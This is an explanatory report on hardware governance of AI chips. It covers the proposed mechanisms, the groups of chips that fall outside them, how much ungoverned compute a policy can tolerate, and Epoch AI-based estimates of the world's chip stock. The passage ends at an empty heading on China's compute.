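# AI chips outside hardware governance: existing stock, rival-made chips and grey markets

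## What hardware governance is and which chips lie outside it

Hardware governance means regulating artificial intelligence through the chips that train and run it. Under most proposals, chip makers would build in features that report where a chip is or how its owner uses it, or that limit that use. Researchers call these features hardware-enabled mechanisms. They can be in the chip, in its firmware (the low-level software that controls the chip) or in the server that houses it. The idea attracts interest because the United States struggles to enforce its restrictions on exporting its best AI chips to China, and because the parties to a future AI treaty would need a way to check on one another.

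A governed chip is an AI chip with a working mechanism of the kind the rules require. Any other AI chip is ungoverned. Coverage is the share of relevant computing power that comes from governed chips. If coverage is low, anyone who wants to avoid the rules can use ungoverned chips.

### AI chips, FLOP and H100-equivalents

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built or mainly used to train and run AI models. Many are graphics processing units (GPUs), which descend from video-game graphics cards, and Nvidia is the best-known maker. Google has its own chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs). All AI accelerators do very large numbers of simple multiplications and additions at once, which make up most of the computation in a neural network. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, cite an estimate that high-end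 data-centre AI chips were less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, so a rule for these chips could have little effect on the rest of the industry.

One addition or multiplication of this kind is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and the size of a training run is the number of FLOP it took. The EU's AI Act, for example, places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models whose training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The H100, a widely used Nvidia data-centre chip, can perform at most about 2 × 10^15 operations per second on 8-bit numbers. At that rate, one H100 would take about 160 years to reach the EU's threshold, and 10,000 would take about six days. Real training is slower because no workload keeps a chip at its peak rate.

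Extra chips help only if they can work on the same model together. Each one handles part of the model or part of the data, and they have to exchange results constantly, so developers put them close together and join them with very fast links. According to O'Gara and colleagues, a frontier training run (one about as large as the largest of its time) typically uses more than 100,000 H100s. Clusters of that size are hard to hide, which is part of the appeal of governing hardware. The need for a single site may be weakening, though. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that startups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) using chips on different continents, linked by ordinary internet connections. Those models are small by frontier standards.

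To add up different kinds of chips, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e), usually by dividing each chip's peak 8-bit processing speed by the H100's. The research group Epoch AI does this for the whole market. Its *AI chips* page counts the roughly 800,000 TPUs that Google's supplier Broadcom shipped in the third quarter of 2026 as 2 million H100e, or about 2.5 each.

The measure's weakness is that it uses peak computing power, which a chip reaches only if data always arrives in time. A chip answering users' requests often has to wait for its memory, and a chip in a large cluster may have to wait for other chips. In November 2026 Epoch AI published an index that takes memory and chip-to-chip communication into account. By that index, the world's capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6 times in a year, against 2.6 times for 8-bit computing power. The gap between peak and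 actual performance matters particularly for ungoverned chips, because some are gaming cards with modest memory and slow links. A thousand H100e of gaming cards would be much less useful for frontier training than a thousand actual H100s.

### The main mechanisms

*Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes a form of location verification in which servers at known places send the chip a short message, or ping, and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply after *t* seconds means the chip is within *ct*/2 of the server, where *c* is the speed of light. If a server in Singapore gets its reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip is less than 1,500 km away and cannot be in mainland China. An owner can make the chip look farther away by delaying the reply, but would need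 the secret key with which the chip signs its replies to make it look nearer.

An operating licence is a digital key that a chip needs to run and that the manufacturer or a regulator renews from time to time. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) proposes enforcing the licence with a dedicated security module on every high-performance data-centre chip. In the "offline" variant, the chip needs no connection. Its operations use up the licence, and when the licence runs out, the chip slows down or stops. One scheme Ansari describes would cut an unlicensed chip to 1% of its performance.

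Usage metering counts the operations a chip performs, so that a regulator can calculate the size of a training run without relying on the developer's figure. H100s already have counters that could do this. Ansari considers them the weakest option against someone determined to cheat, because Nvidia designed them for debugging and firmware can access them. The researcher James Petrie has a more secure design, which spreads 10,000 small security blocks across the chip. At about 40,000 transistors each, the blocks would use half a percent of the H100's 80 billion transistors.

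Workload verification goes further by checking what the chip computed, such as whether a run used the declared data or whether a declared safety test took place. The inspector should learn this without seeing the developer's code. One method uses a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off area of the chip that can sign statements about what ran inside it. In another, the developer saves snapshots of the model during training so that an inspector can later replay a few segments of the training and compare the results.

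Some proposals combine several of these functions. Petrie and Aarne (2025) set out a "flexible hardware-enabled guarantee", in which a second processor next to the AI chip monitors it and enforces whatever rules the parties have agreed on. In a companion report, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) see its main advantage in international agreements.

### What exists at the end of 2026

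Nvidia already offers location checking through Fleet Intelligence, a software service introduced in 2025 that data-centre customers can now install for free. According to the hardware news site Wccftech, the location feature began as an opt-in, shows the country where a chip is running and includes no kill switch. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require the service for "neoclouds" (companies that rent out GPU capacity) outside the United States. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites Bloomberg's description of this as a shift from Nvidia's earlier opposition to tighter controls. Nvidia said that over 100,000 data-centre GPUs currently use the service; 100,000 is an eighth of the number of TPUs that Broadcom shipped in a single quarter.

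Whether a stricter, compulsory version is practical is disputed. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking rules in the Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, has since said Nvidia's staff told him in private that the tracking was feasible. The staff put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment.

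Attestation, a signed report from the chip that it is genuine and its firmware is unaltered, is also on the market. Intel's documentation lists a service that provides it for Nvidia's H100 and B200, one chip at a time or several together. Workload verification can build on attestation but requires much more, because a genuine chip with unaltered firmware can still run an undeclared training job.

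The evidence beyond that point comes from experiments. Ansari reports that software has identified AI training from power use and network traffic with 95% accuracy on cloud data, but nobody has systematically tested it on users who disguise their work. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) reports measurements of the current an Nvidia H200 draws, as a check on what its operator says it is running. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose a device that would record a fingerprint of all data entering or leaving a data centre, so that inspectors can ask for the originals later. They have specified the device and expect that a small team could build a demonstration model in a few months.

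Tamper-resistant metering, licences that a hostile owner cannot bypass, and the guarantee processor are still designs. Ansari rates them as needing research and development. He repeats an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to 4 years to build such features and another 4 years to get them into wide use. If the firms started in January 2027, the features would reach wide use between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

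### Five groups of chips that a mandate can miss

**Legacy chips** are those that makers sold before the requirement took effect. A chip can become one quickly. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence service can monitor the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, but Nvidia offers the service's signed attestation only on the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. A rule that required attestation through this service would therefore exclude every H100. Intel's service does attest H100s, so the obstacle is at least partly software, and some legacy chips may be easier to bring under such a rule than others.

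Most proposals deliberately leave **consumer GPUs** ungoverned. CNAS wants mechanisms mainly on data-centre chips, with limited ones on gaming cards only if those cards come under export controls. Yet O'Gara and colleagues report that customers have bought Nvidia's gaming cards in bulk and linked them to train AI, in breach of Nvidia's terms of service. The cards can be cheaper than data-centre chips, and some have fallen outside export rules.

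Another group is **chips from makers the rule does not bind**. Nvidia's new requirement applies only to Nvidia's products, so it doesn't cover Google's TPUs, including all 2 million H100e shipped in that one quarter. A TPU in one of Google's American data centres would also be outside the Chip Security Act, which covers only chips that someone exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country, according to the text quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026). TPUs could still be governed, since American law could easily reach Google if it were drafted to do so.

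**Smuggled and second-hand chips** are no longer held by the buyer on record. CNAS recounts a reported case in which a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller and installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors, then shipped them to China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips in them (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). A smuggled chip may still contain a governance mechanism. If that is a location check, the chip would stop reporting or report from the wrong place but keep working, whereas a secure licence would eventually make it stop working.

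The last group is **chips made in rival states**, where the government imposing the mandate has no authority over the factories. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, runs on the company's own Ascend chips. Epoch AI estimates that it has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

The groups overlap. A smuggled H100 is also a legacy chip, so adding separate estimates of smuggled and legacy chips will count it twice.

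### The dispute over reach

Sceptics argue that governance mechanisms bind only those who comply. Smugglers will leave off the tracking software that a cloud company with a reputation to protect would install. Sceptics also doubt that better hardware would solve this, because the owner has physical access to the chip and plenty of time to attack it. CNAS, which favours on-chip mechanisms, concedes that commercial versions are not typically built to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access. On the sceptics' account, the rules burden lawful users, while the intended targets collect older chips or buy from a maker outside the system.

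Supporters answer that evaders have few suppliers to choose from. TSMC in Taiwan dominates the fabrication of advanced AI chips, Nvidia dominates their design, and the most advanced factories depend on machines from the Dutch firm ASML. CNAS concludes that a small number of allied countries could ensure that every cutting-edge chip has a mechanism built in, so that it would no longer matter whether buyers were willing to install one. Sales growth also supports their case. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of newly sold chips has risen about 2.5 times a year since 2024, and at that pace the computing power sold each year exceeds that of all earlier years combined. It also estimates that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips.

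Both arguments can be right. Growth in governed chips lowers the ungoverned share of computing power but doesn't reduce the absolute amount on chips outside the regime, which may be enough for a dangerous project even when the share looks small. The supporters' case is also weaker today than it would be with finished mechanisms. In 2026 Nvidia requires software that customers install, which is very exposed to the sceptics' objection. A licence built into every new chip would be much less exposed, but it is years away, and Ansari warns that chip-making may not stay this concentrated for much longer than the mechanisms take to develop and spread.

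According to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), distributed training is less efficient than training in one place and needs more chips in total, so a register that includes most chips is hard to evade. But distributed training methods are also getting better at combining different kinds of hardware, so a developer could keep its registered chips under a reporting threshold and make up the difference with old, unregistered ones.

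## How much ungoverned compute a policy can tolerate

How much a pool of old, unregistered chips undermines a policy depends on what the policy is for. A government that only wants to know whether its exported chips have ended up in China can ignore chips in Texas, but a treaty meant to stop anyone from training a model above a certain size has to cover large groups of chips wherever they are. Coverage of 95% could therefore be ample for some policies and far too low for others.

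### Targeted and comprehensive deployment

In their report on international uses of the guarantee processor, Aarne and Petrie distinguish two scales of deployment. Targeted deployment puts mechanisms on a subset of AI chips that causes particular concern. Comprehensive deployment puts them on all new data-centre AI chips, so that everyone has to follow the same norms. Even comprehensive deployment leaves out chips already sold, and Aarne and Petrie would probably exempt gaming cards too.

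A second choice is between verification and enforcement. Verification lets owners prove what their chips did, but they can also decline to, so it works only if someone can punish a refusal. With enforcement, the mechanism blocks the forbidden computation. A hidden chip escapes verification but not secure enforcement, so the choice affects how much compute can end up ungoverned. Aarne and Petrie worry that a government might let some of its chips "go missing", install them in a secret data centre and deny all knowledge. That denial is plausible only if some chips go missing anyway, so a low rate of ordinary losses makes this cheating harder.

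### What each goal requires

Enforcing export controls requires mechanisms only on chips going to buyers or countries where diversion (sending chips on to a destination the export rules forbid) is likely. Chips that stay in the United States matter little, so the share of risky exports with a mechanism is a better measure of success than the share of the world's computing power on governed chips. The share of risky exports covered has to be high because smugglers can choose what they buy. If 90% of the chips sold in a transit country have location checks, smugglers will look for the other 10%.

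A policy can still tolerate some leakage if it is small compared with the computing power the target country already has. Another 50,000 H100s would add 5% to the computing power of a country with a million H100e, but they would matter far more to a country with none. Part of the benefit of governed chips also doesn't depend on how many other chips are governed. Aarne and Petrie note that the United States has extended its restrictions to several countries out of fear that buyers there would pass chips on to China. An honest buyer in such a country could use location checks to show that it still has its chips, even if no other buyer there has governed chips. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that this could let companies keep selling to countries that would otherwise come under controls.

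Checking that a few known developers follow the rules also requires hardware governance only in the data centres where they train and test their models. O'Gara and colleagues favour this approach because overseeing the handful of companies at the frontier is more feasible than overseeing every startup and university with AI hardware. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025, Anthropic probably over 1 million and xAI 600,000 to 700,000. Together with the frontier laboratories inside Google and Meta, they probably had less than half of the world's AI computing power. Rules that apply only to these five developers could be checked without governing the rest.

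Within each developer's fleet, however, coverage has to be nearly complete. Aarne and Petrie argue that if a developer provides verified accounts of almost all the significant work in a data centre, observers can infer that no large undeclared run took place there. Patchy accounts don't support that inference. Observers can also check that every model the developer releases matches a verified run. The developer could still train a model secretly in an ungoverned data centre, but it couldn't release the model without revealing the undeclared run, and it has little reason to spend huge sums on a model it can't sell. If governed chips are very scarce, Aarne and Petrie would use them only for safety and capability tests on the finished model, which take far fewer chips than verifying the whole training run.

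A developer's fleet is hard to define because OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips from cloud companies. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent the whole of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, about 300,000 H100e. The rules would have to apply to the chips a developer uses, whoever owns them. The number of chips covered could also grow quickly. Epoch AI calculates that if the two leading developers quadruple their computing power every year while the world total triples, their combined share will rise from 20% to about 80% within five years. Checking the known developers would then mean governing most of the world's AI chips.

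A worldwide limit on training needs comprehensive deployment of hardware governance and some way of handling older chips, and its success depends on the absolute amount of compute left outside it. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who fear that AI much smarter than people would lead to human extinction, propose a treaty led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. They argue that the risk comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, and so reject the objection that the treaty needn't track down existing chips because new ones will soon vastly outnumber them.

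The draft treaty would leave chips unmonitored only in groups equivalent to 16 H100s or fewer. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Countries would have 120 days to bring larger groups into declared facilities. Aarne and Petrie would tolerate more unmonitored compute. They expect a census of existing chips to miss some, but think governments could reduce the missed compute until it was comparable to other marginal sources, such as gaming cards. They don't think the missed chips would prevent a regime from governing the most powerful models.

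The total stock still matters to a worldwide limit, because the larger it is, the more compute inspectors could miss. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that a small fraction of all AI computing power could fall within the margin of error of verification methods. Epoch AI estimates that makers had sold roughly 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, so an error of 1% would be 200,000 H100e.

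### How many chips a training run takes

To see whether 200,000 chips is a lot, one has to convert chips into training runs:

run size = chips × peak FLOP per second × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the fraction of their peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. An H100 can perform 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, half as many as on the less precise 8-bit numbers. If it runs at 40% utilisation for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, it performs

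989 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10^6 ≈ 3.4 × 10^21 FLOP.

Dividing the size of a run by this figure gives the number of H100s it needs. The table also gives the number for a year-long run and compares the 100-day number with the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025.

| Run size (FLOP) | H100s for 100 days | H100s for a year | 100-day number as share of 20 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 290 | 80 | 0.0015% |
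| 10^25 | 2,900 | 800 | 0.015% |
| 10^26 | 29,000 | 8,000 | 0.15% |
| 5 × 10^26 | 146,000 | 40,000 | 0.7% |
| 10^27 | 293,000 | 80,000 | 1.5% |

The last two rows correspond to the largest runs with public estimates. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. *AI Loops 101 (Part 3). Beyond AI Training* (Parekh, 2026) cites a later *New York Times* figure about twice as large, "nearly an octillion" (10^27) calculations to train OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

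High coverage can therefore still leave enough ungoverned compute for a large training run. If mechanisms covered 99% of 20 million H100e, the other 1% could in principle do a run of nearly 7 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days, more than Grok 4 took. Ruling out a 10^26 FLOP run would require coverage above 99.85%, and ruling out a 10^25 FLOP run would require coverage above 99.985%. If the stock tripled, as Epoch AI estimates it did in 2025, and coverage stayed at 99%, the ungoverned compute would triple too. Likewise, an auditor who wanted to rule out an undeclared 10^26 FLOP run at OpenAI would have to account for more than 98% of its 1.7 million H100e.

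These numbers depend on the assumptions. Halving utilisation to 20% doubles the number of chips needed, while training with 8-bit numbers at the same utilisation halves it. The length of the run is probably the easiest thing for an evader to change. A 10^26 run needs about 98,000 H100s to finish in 30 days, but only about 8,000 to finish in a year. For a commercial developer, the drawback of a very long run is that better chips and methods appear while it is under way. According to Epoch AI, longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, but run lengths may stop growing around 2027. A secret project with no product to launch could accept a longer run.

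The table also leaves out compute used for experiments. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final training run than for GPT-4.5's, but probably more for GPT-5's development as a whole. An evader who had to invent methods would need more compute than the table shows, while one who copied published methods could need an amount closer to the table's figures.

In practice, how low a worldwide limit can be set depends on what inspectors can find. Scher and colleagues think that data centres with 100,000 chips are easy to find and those with 10,000 probably fairly easy. They are unsure about 1,000 chips and expect finding fewer than 100 to be quite difficult. A 100-day run of 10^26 FLOP needs 29,000 chips, well above the 10,000-chip level, while a year-long run of the same size needs slightly fewer than 10,000. Their own limit of 10^24 FLOP is much harder to police, since 290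 chips could break it in 100 days.

The proposed treaty sets a low limit of 16 H100s on unmonitored clusters. Its drafters calculate that, using 8-bit numbers at 50% utilisation, 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP, the level at which the treaty requires monitoring, and two years to reach 10^24. They might lower the limit to eight chips if necessary, but they couldn't go much lower before the rules affected ordinary consumers. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, 100 high-end gaming GPUs have the computing power of 33 H100s, so 16 H100s are equivalent to about 48 of these gaming cards.

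### Why scattered chips count for less

The calculation so far assumes that the remainder is one cluster with one owner. Ungoverned chips spread across many places are less useful for a large training run. Chips have to exchange results constantly during training, so slow links leave them waiting much of the time and lower the utilisation in the formula. If 29,000 scattered chips achieved 10% utilisation instead of 40%, they would complete 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days instead of 10^26. Someone would also have to get hold of them all. A thousand universities with 30 old H100s each have enough chips between them for a 10^26 FLOP run, but no one is in a position to carry it out.

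In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart worry about training runs that combine many separate clusters of 5,000 chips. Each cluster would need only about 6 megawatts, and many existing data centres could host one. Six such sites would have enough H100s for a 10^26 FLOP run in 100 days, if the links between them were good enough to keep utilisation at 40%. Scher and Thiergart conclude that inspectors should track chips from the factory onwards, as well as search for suspicious data centres.

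Aarne and Petrie doubt that anyone will ever be able to train models that are very powerful for their time across large numbers of home computers. If so, the ungoverned chips that matter for a worldwide limit are roughly those that one actor could assemble in blocks of thousands. Better methods of training over the internet would make smaller blocks usable. Governed chips also need some restriction, because an evader could combine them with ungoverned ones. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest a minimal rule that would restrict only the total size of the cluster a chip can work in.

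### Running and adapting existing models

Running a trained model takes far fewer chips than training one. Training passes trillions of words through the model and repeatedly adjusts it, whereas answering a question involves a few thousand words at most and no adjustment. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, according to Scher and colleagues. About 880 H100s could do that in 100 days. At one byte each, the model's 671 billion parameters fit into the 1,280 gigabytes of memory on 16 H100s. The draft treaty leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored, so an unmonitored cluster could run a model that the treaty would forbid anyone to train.

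Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further to adapt it, usually falls in between. For models that predate the treaty, Scher and colleagues propose a stricter limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training. They accept that governments can't stop people from using models that are already public, but think governments can prevent large modifications. By their own figures, however, 16 H100s take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP, so the owner of a legal, unmonitored cluster of that size could exceed the limit in just over 73 days.

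Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that a few chips are enough to break rules on fine-tuning or use, although doing so on a large scale takes more. They would keep the weights (the trained parameters) of powerful models on governed chips, so that a malicious group with a few ungoverned chips would have nothing very dangerous to run. This can't work for models whose developers publish the weights, and Epoch AI describes open-weight models like DeepSeek as "not too far behind in quality". A coverage target is poorly suited to preventing misuse of those models, because no realistic target would leave only a handful of chips ungoverned.

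### Does algorithmic progress defeat the target?

A limit in FLOP only indirectly limits what models can do, and it has to be tightened as AI methods become more efficient. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, their limit of 16 H100s would have to fall to about five after one year and to less than one after three to keep the same level out of reach. Eventually, consumer computers would be enough to reach it. Progress can also be sudden. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the compute required by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of average progress, and another such jump might come with little warning. The draft treaty therefore restricts AI research as well as hardware.

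A model's size was already an unreliable guide to its ability in 2025. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had trained on an unusually large scale, disappointed many people. Josh You of Epoch AI believes that OpenAI thought it was worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model.

Aarne and Petrie reply that better algorithms usually help large training runs as well, so those with the most computing power will probably stay ahead. They can then use their more capable models to develop countermeasures against whatever weaker models make possible. On this view, it is enough to govern the frontier as it moves, without defending a fixed limit forever.

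Suppose an evader has 2,900 ungoverned H100s, enough for a 10^25 FLOP training run in 100 days, while the leading developers do runs of 10^27 FLOP. If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year, the evader could match today's leading models in a little over four years without buying more chips. It would need longer if the leading developers kept their methods secret. By then the leading developers would still have at least 100 times as much compute for a run, and the same algorithms or better. The compute gap would probably be wider, because training compute at the frontier has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. The reply is therefore right about the evader's relative position, but the evader could still eventually obtain a model as capable as today's best.

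For rules on known developers, that is good enough. These rules are meant to oversee whoever is training the most capable models, and an evader with 2,900 chips isn't one of them. Regulators do have to keep raising the threshold, or the rules will apply to more and more routine work. Lee (2025) calculated that the largest data center at the time could complete more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs a month, and expected Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to manage over 225 a month by the end of 2027.

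How much ungoverned compute export controls can tolerate depends on their goal. A rival with a tenth of the computing power will tend to stay behind if both sides have the same algorithms, so a government that wants to preserve a lead can tolerate that much. If the government wants to keep the rival from gaining a particular capability, such as automated hacking, that amount is too much because the controls would only delay the rival.

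The reply fails for a fixed worldwide cap because it relies on someone being free to train larger models and use them for defence, which the cap prohibits. Law-abiding developers would have to stop at the limit while hidden chips became more useful every year. Aarne and Petrie see a similar problem with using compute caps to preserve the balance of power between states. Algorithms would keep improving under the caps, and a state with more chips could use AI systems to improve its algorithms faster.

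A worldwide rule that let the frontier advance, for instance by requiring safety tests for all runs above a rising threshold, would fare better, but it would still depend on defenders keeping up with attackers. Scher and colleagues doubt they can, and give biological weapons as a possible case where attacks take few resources and defence is infeasibly hard. If they are right, a worldwide regime needs a fixed cap, and at the current rate of progress governments would have to cut the remaining ungoverned compute by two-thirds every year or slow the research.

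## Counting the chips already in use

A government has to know how much ungoverned compute exists before it can reduce it. At the end of 2026, that means counting nearly every AI chip in the world, because the mechanisms a strict regime would require exist only as designs. Chipmakers rarely publish how many chips they sell, so Epoch AI works out the numbers from their financial accounts.

### From revenue to a number of chips

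Nvidia is the easiest maker to estimate. It reports its data-centre revenue every quarter and separates computing products from networking equipment. Epoch AI takes the computing revenue, which was $102.3 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, and removes a few per cent for software and cloud services. It splits the rest among chip models, mostly using what Nvidia's executives tell investors, and then applies this formula to each model:

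H100e = (revenue ÷ price per chip) × (model's peak 8-bit speed ÷ H100's peak 8-bit speed)

The B300 was Nvidia's leading chip in late 2025. The data behind Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* imply B300 sales of about $23.3 billion in the third quarter of that year. At $43,000 each, that is 541,000 chips. A B300 is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, so these chips are equivalent to 1.37 million H100s, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.16 million to 1.61 million.

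The price is the least certain number in the formula. Nvidia seems to have stopped publishing list prices for its leading chips after the A100, the model before the H100, and some of its revenue comes from complete servers. In late 2025 Jensen Huang said that Nvidia had sold 4 million Hopper-generation chips (H100s and H200s) outside China for $100 billion, or $25,000 each. Epoch AI's breakdown of Nvidia's revenue assigns about $126 billion to those chips. That would be 5 million chips at $25,000 each, but 4.2 million at $30,000.

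Huang's figures can also be used to check Epoch AI's model. Huang put sales outside China up to October 2025 at 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million chips from the newer Blackwell generation, which includes the B300. The model estimates 4.3 million Hopper and 2.54 million Blackwell chips. The Blackwell shortfall matters more because each Blackwell chip is worth about 2.5 H100e. If Huang's round numbers are exact, the model is about 860,000 H100e too low, or 8% of its Nvidia total.

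That is a good result for a calculation based on press reports of prices, but it would be useless for detecting missing chips. A treaty inspector who compared declared chips with this estimate could overlook 860,000 H100e, enough for about 30 simultaneous training runs of 10^26 FLOP.

There is less evidence on other makers. Google doesn't disclose TPU volumes, so Epoch AI estimates what Google pays Broadcom and divides that by an estimated price per chip, based on production costs and Broadcom's profit margin. For Huawei, it combines outside analysts' estimates. It is least confident in its numbers for Amazon's Trainium chips, which depend mainly on one company disclosure, a few known data centres and limited analyst coverage. In most of the 90% intervals in Epoch AI's sales data, the upper bound is about twice the lower bound.

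### The world total and the makers' shares

In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's total at more than 15 million H100 equivalents. The detailed figures from the end of that month add up to 18.1 million. Nvidia's chips account for 63% of that total, Google's for 17%, Amazon's for 10%, AMD's for 6% and Huawei's for 4%. Chips designed by four American companies therefore provide about 96% of the computing power counted.

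Even 18.1 million was too low for the end of 2025, because the data for the last quarter were incomplete. Nvidia's data ended on 26 October, Google's on 2 November and AMD's at the end of September. If Nvidia and Google kept selling at their October pace, they added another 2.4 million H100e by the end of December, for a total of 20.5 million. This is consistent with the roughly 20 million that Epoch AI published later.

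Sales in 2026 have since pushed the stock above that figure too. According to Epoch AI's sales data, updated on 24 November 2026, Broadcom shipped 2 million H100e of TPUs in the third quarter alone, almost two-thirds of all the TPU capacity in the January count. If total sales in 2026 are 2.5 times those of 2025, in line with the recent trend, the stock will exceed 50 million H100e by the end of the year. The ownership figures below are for the end of 2025, so the shares are a better guide to the present than the absolute amounts.

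### Who owns the chips and where they are

Epoch AI can easily assign custom chips, crediting TPUs to Google and Trainium chips to Amazon, but Nvidia's chips are harder. Nvidia has told investors that its four or five largest customers provide about half of its data-centre revenue, without saying how much each one buys. Epoch AI divides that half among them using analysts' estimates and compares the results with each company's capital spending. For example, analysts attributed about 11% of Nvidia's 2024 data-centre sales to Meta. Epoch AI raised the share to about 13% for 2025, because at 11%, Nvidia chips would have been a shrinking part of Meta's spending during a rapid AI build-out.

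The analysts' estimates can be far off. The research firm Omdia estimated that Meta bought 224,000 of Nvidia's AI chips in 2024. Meta had announced plans to buy 340,000 but never confirmed whether it did.

Using these methods, Epoch AI finds that five hyperscalers (companies that own very large fleets of data centres) held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The five are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) credits Google alone with around 5 million H100e, a quarter of the world total. TPUs account for almost 4 million of that, with an interval of 3.1 million to 4.5 million.

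Legal ownership can be less clear than these figures suggest. Epoch AI notes that outside investors jointly own some of xAI's data centres, and that Meta's planned Hyperion site will have a similar arrangement. A reporting rule would have to specify which partner must report.

The ownership data don't show which country a chip is in, so Epoch AI works that out from customs records and estimates of domestic production. Nearly all advanced AI chips go through packaging plants in Taiwan, which gives the trade a common starting point. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses these records and estimates to put the American share since 2022 at 72% and the Chinese share at about 10%, leaving about 18% for everywhere else.

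The Taiwanese journalist 何 (2026) reports in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* that, according to the same research, the American share of new computing power rose to 78% in the first half of 2026 and China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number. The average chip in China is therefore about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere. A registry that counted chips without regard to their speed would overstate China's computing power almost twofold.

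*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) instead counted large computing clusters and estimated shares of about 75% for the United States and 15% for China. Cluster counts and customs records are prone to different errors, so the American figure is probably about right.

### What the count misses

Some of the gaps in Epoch AI's data are small. Its Nvidia data begin in 2022, and its data for Amazon, AMD and Huawei begin in 2024. Nvidia's leading chip before 2022 was the A100, which has less than a third of an H100's speed, so even a million uncounted A100s would add only 1.6% to a stock of 20 million H100e. Epoch AI also doesn't subtract chips that have failed or been retired, but the Nvidia and Google chips it records before 2024 total 1.6 million H100e. If none of those chips were still in use, the end-2025 total would fall by 8%.

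Chips that aren't running yet are a bigger problem. Makers record revenue when they deliver chips to their immediate customer, often a server assembler, and installation can follow weeks or months later. Makers sold about 3.9 million H100e in the third quarter of 2025. If the average chip takes three months to start running, around a fifth of the 20 million H100e wasn't running at the end of the year. A regulator still has to count these chips, and warehouses and assembly plants are harder to spot than data centres.

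Small makers matter mostly in China. The newsletter ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* lists nine Chinese designers besides Huawei, including Alibaba's T-Head and Baidu's Kunlunxin. Together, the nine had sold chips totaling about 204,000 H100e, which is 1% of the world's stock but more than a fifth of what Chinese makers had produced. Epoch AI has since added one of them, Cambricon, to its sales data.

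The total includes most chips in state facilities, because governments buy from the same makers as everyone else. It would miss any chips a state made in secret, since those would not appear in any company's accounts. The ownership data don't separate governments from other small owners, but *Trends in AI Supercomputers* finds that the share of computing power held by governments and universities has been falling.

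Customs data also have errors. The Federal Reserve (2026) found that American imports under the customs code for GPUs are far below what Nvidia's production at TSMC would suggest, probably because most GPUs cross the border inside servers or graphics cards, which have other codes. Broader codes include these products but mix them with ordinary electronics.

Two countries may also record the same trade differently. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, interprets the difference as a possible sign of smuggling. If the missing $3.2 billion was all H100 servers, at about $35,000 per chip, a count based on Malaysia's export records would place about 90,000 H100s in the wrong country, which would barely change any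 national share.

### How much compute China has

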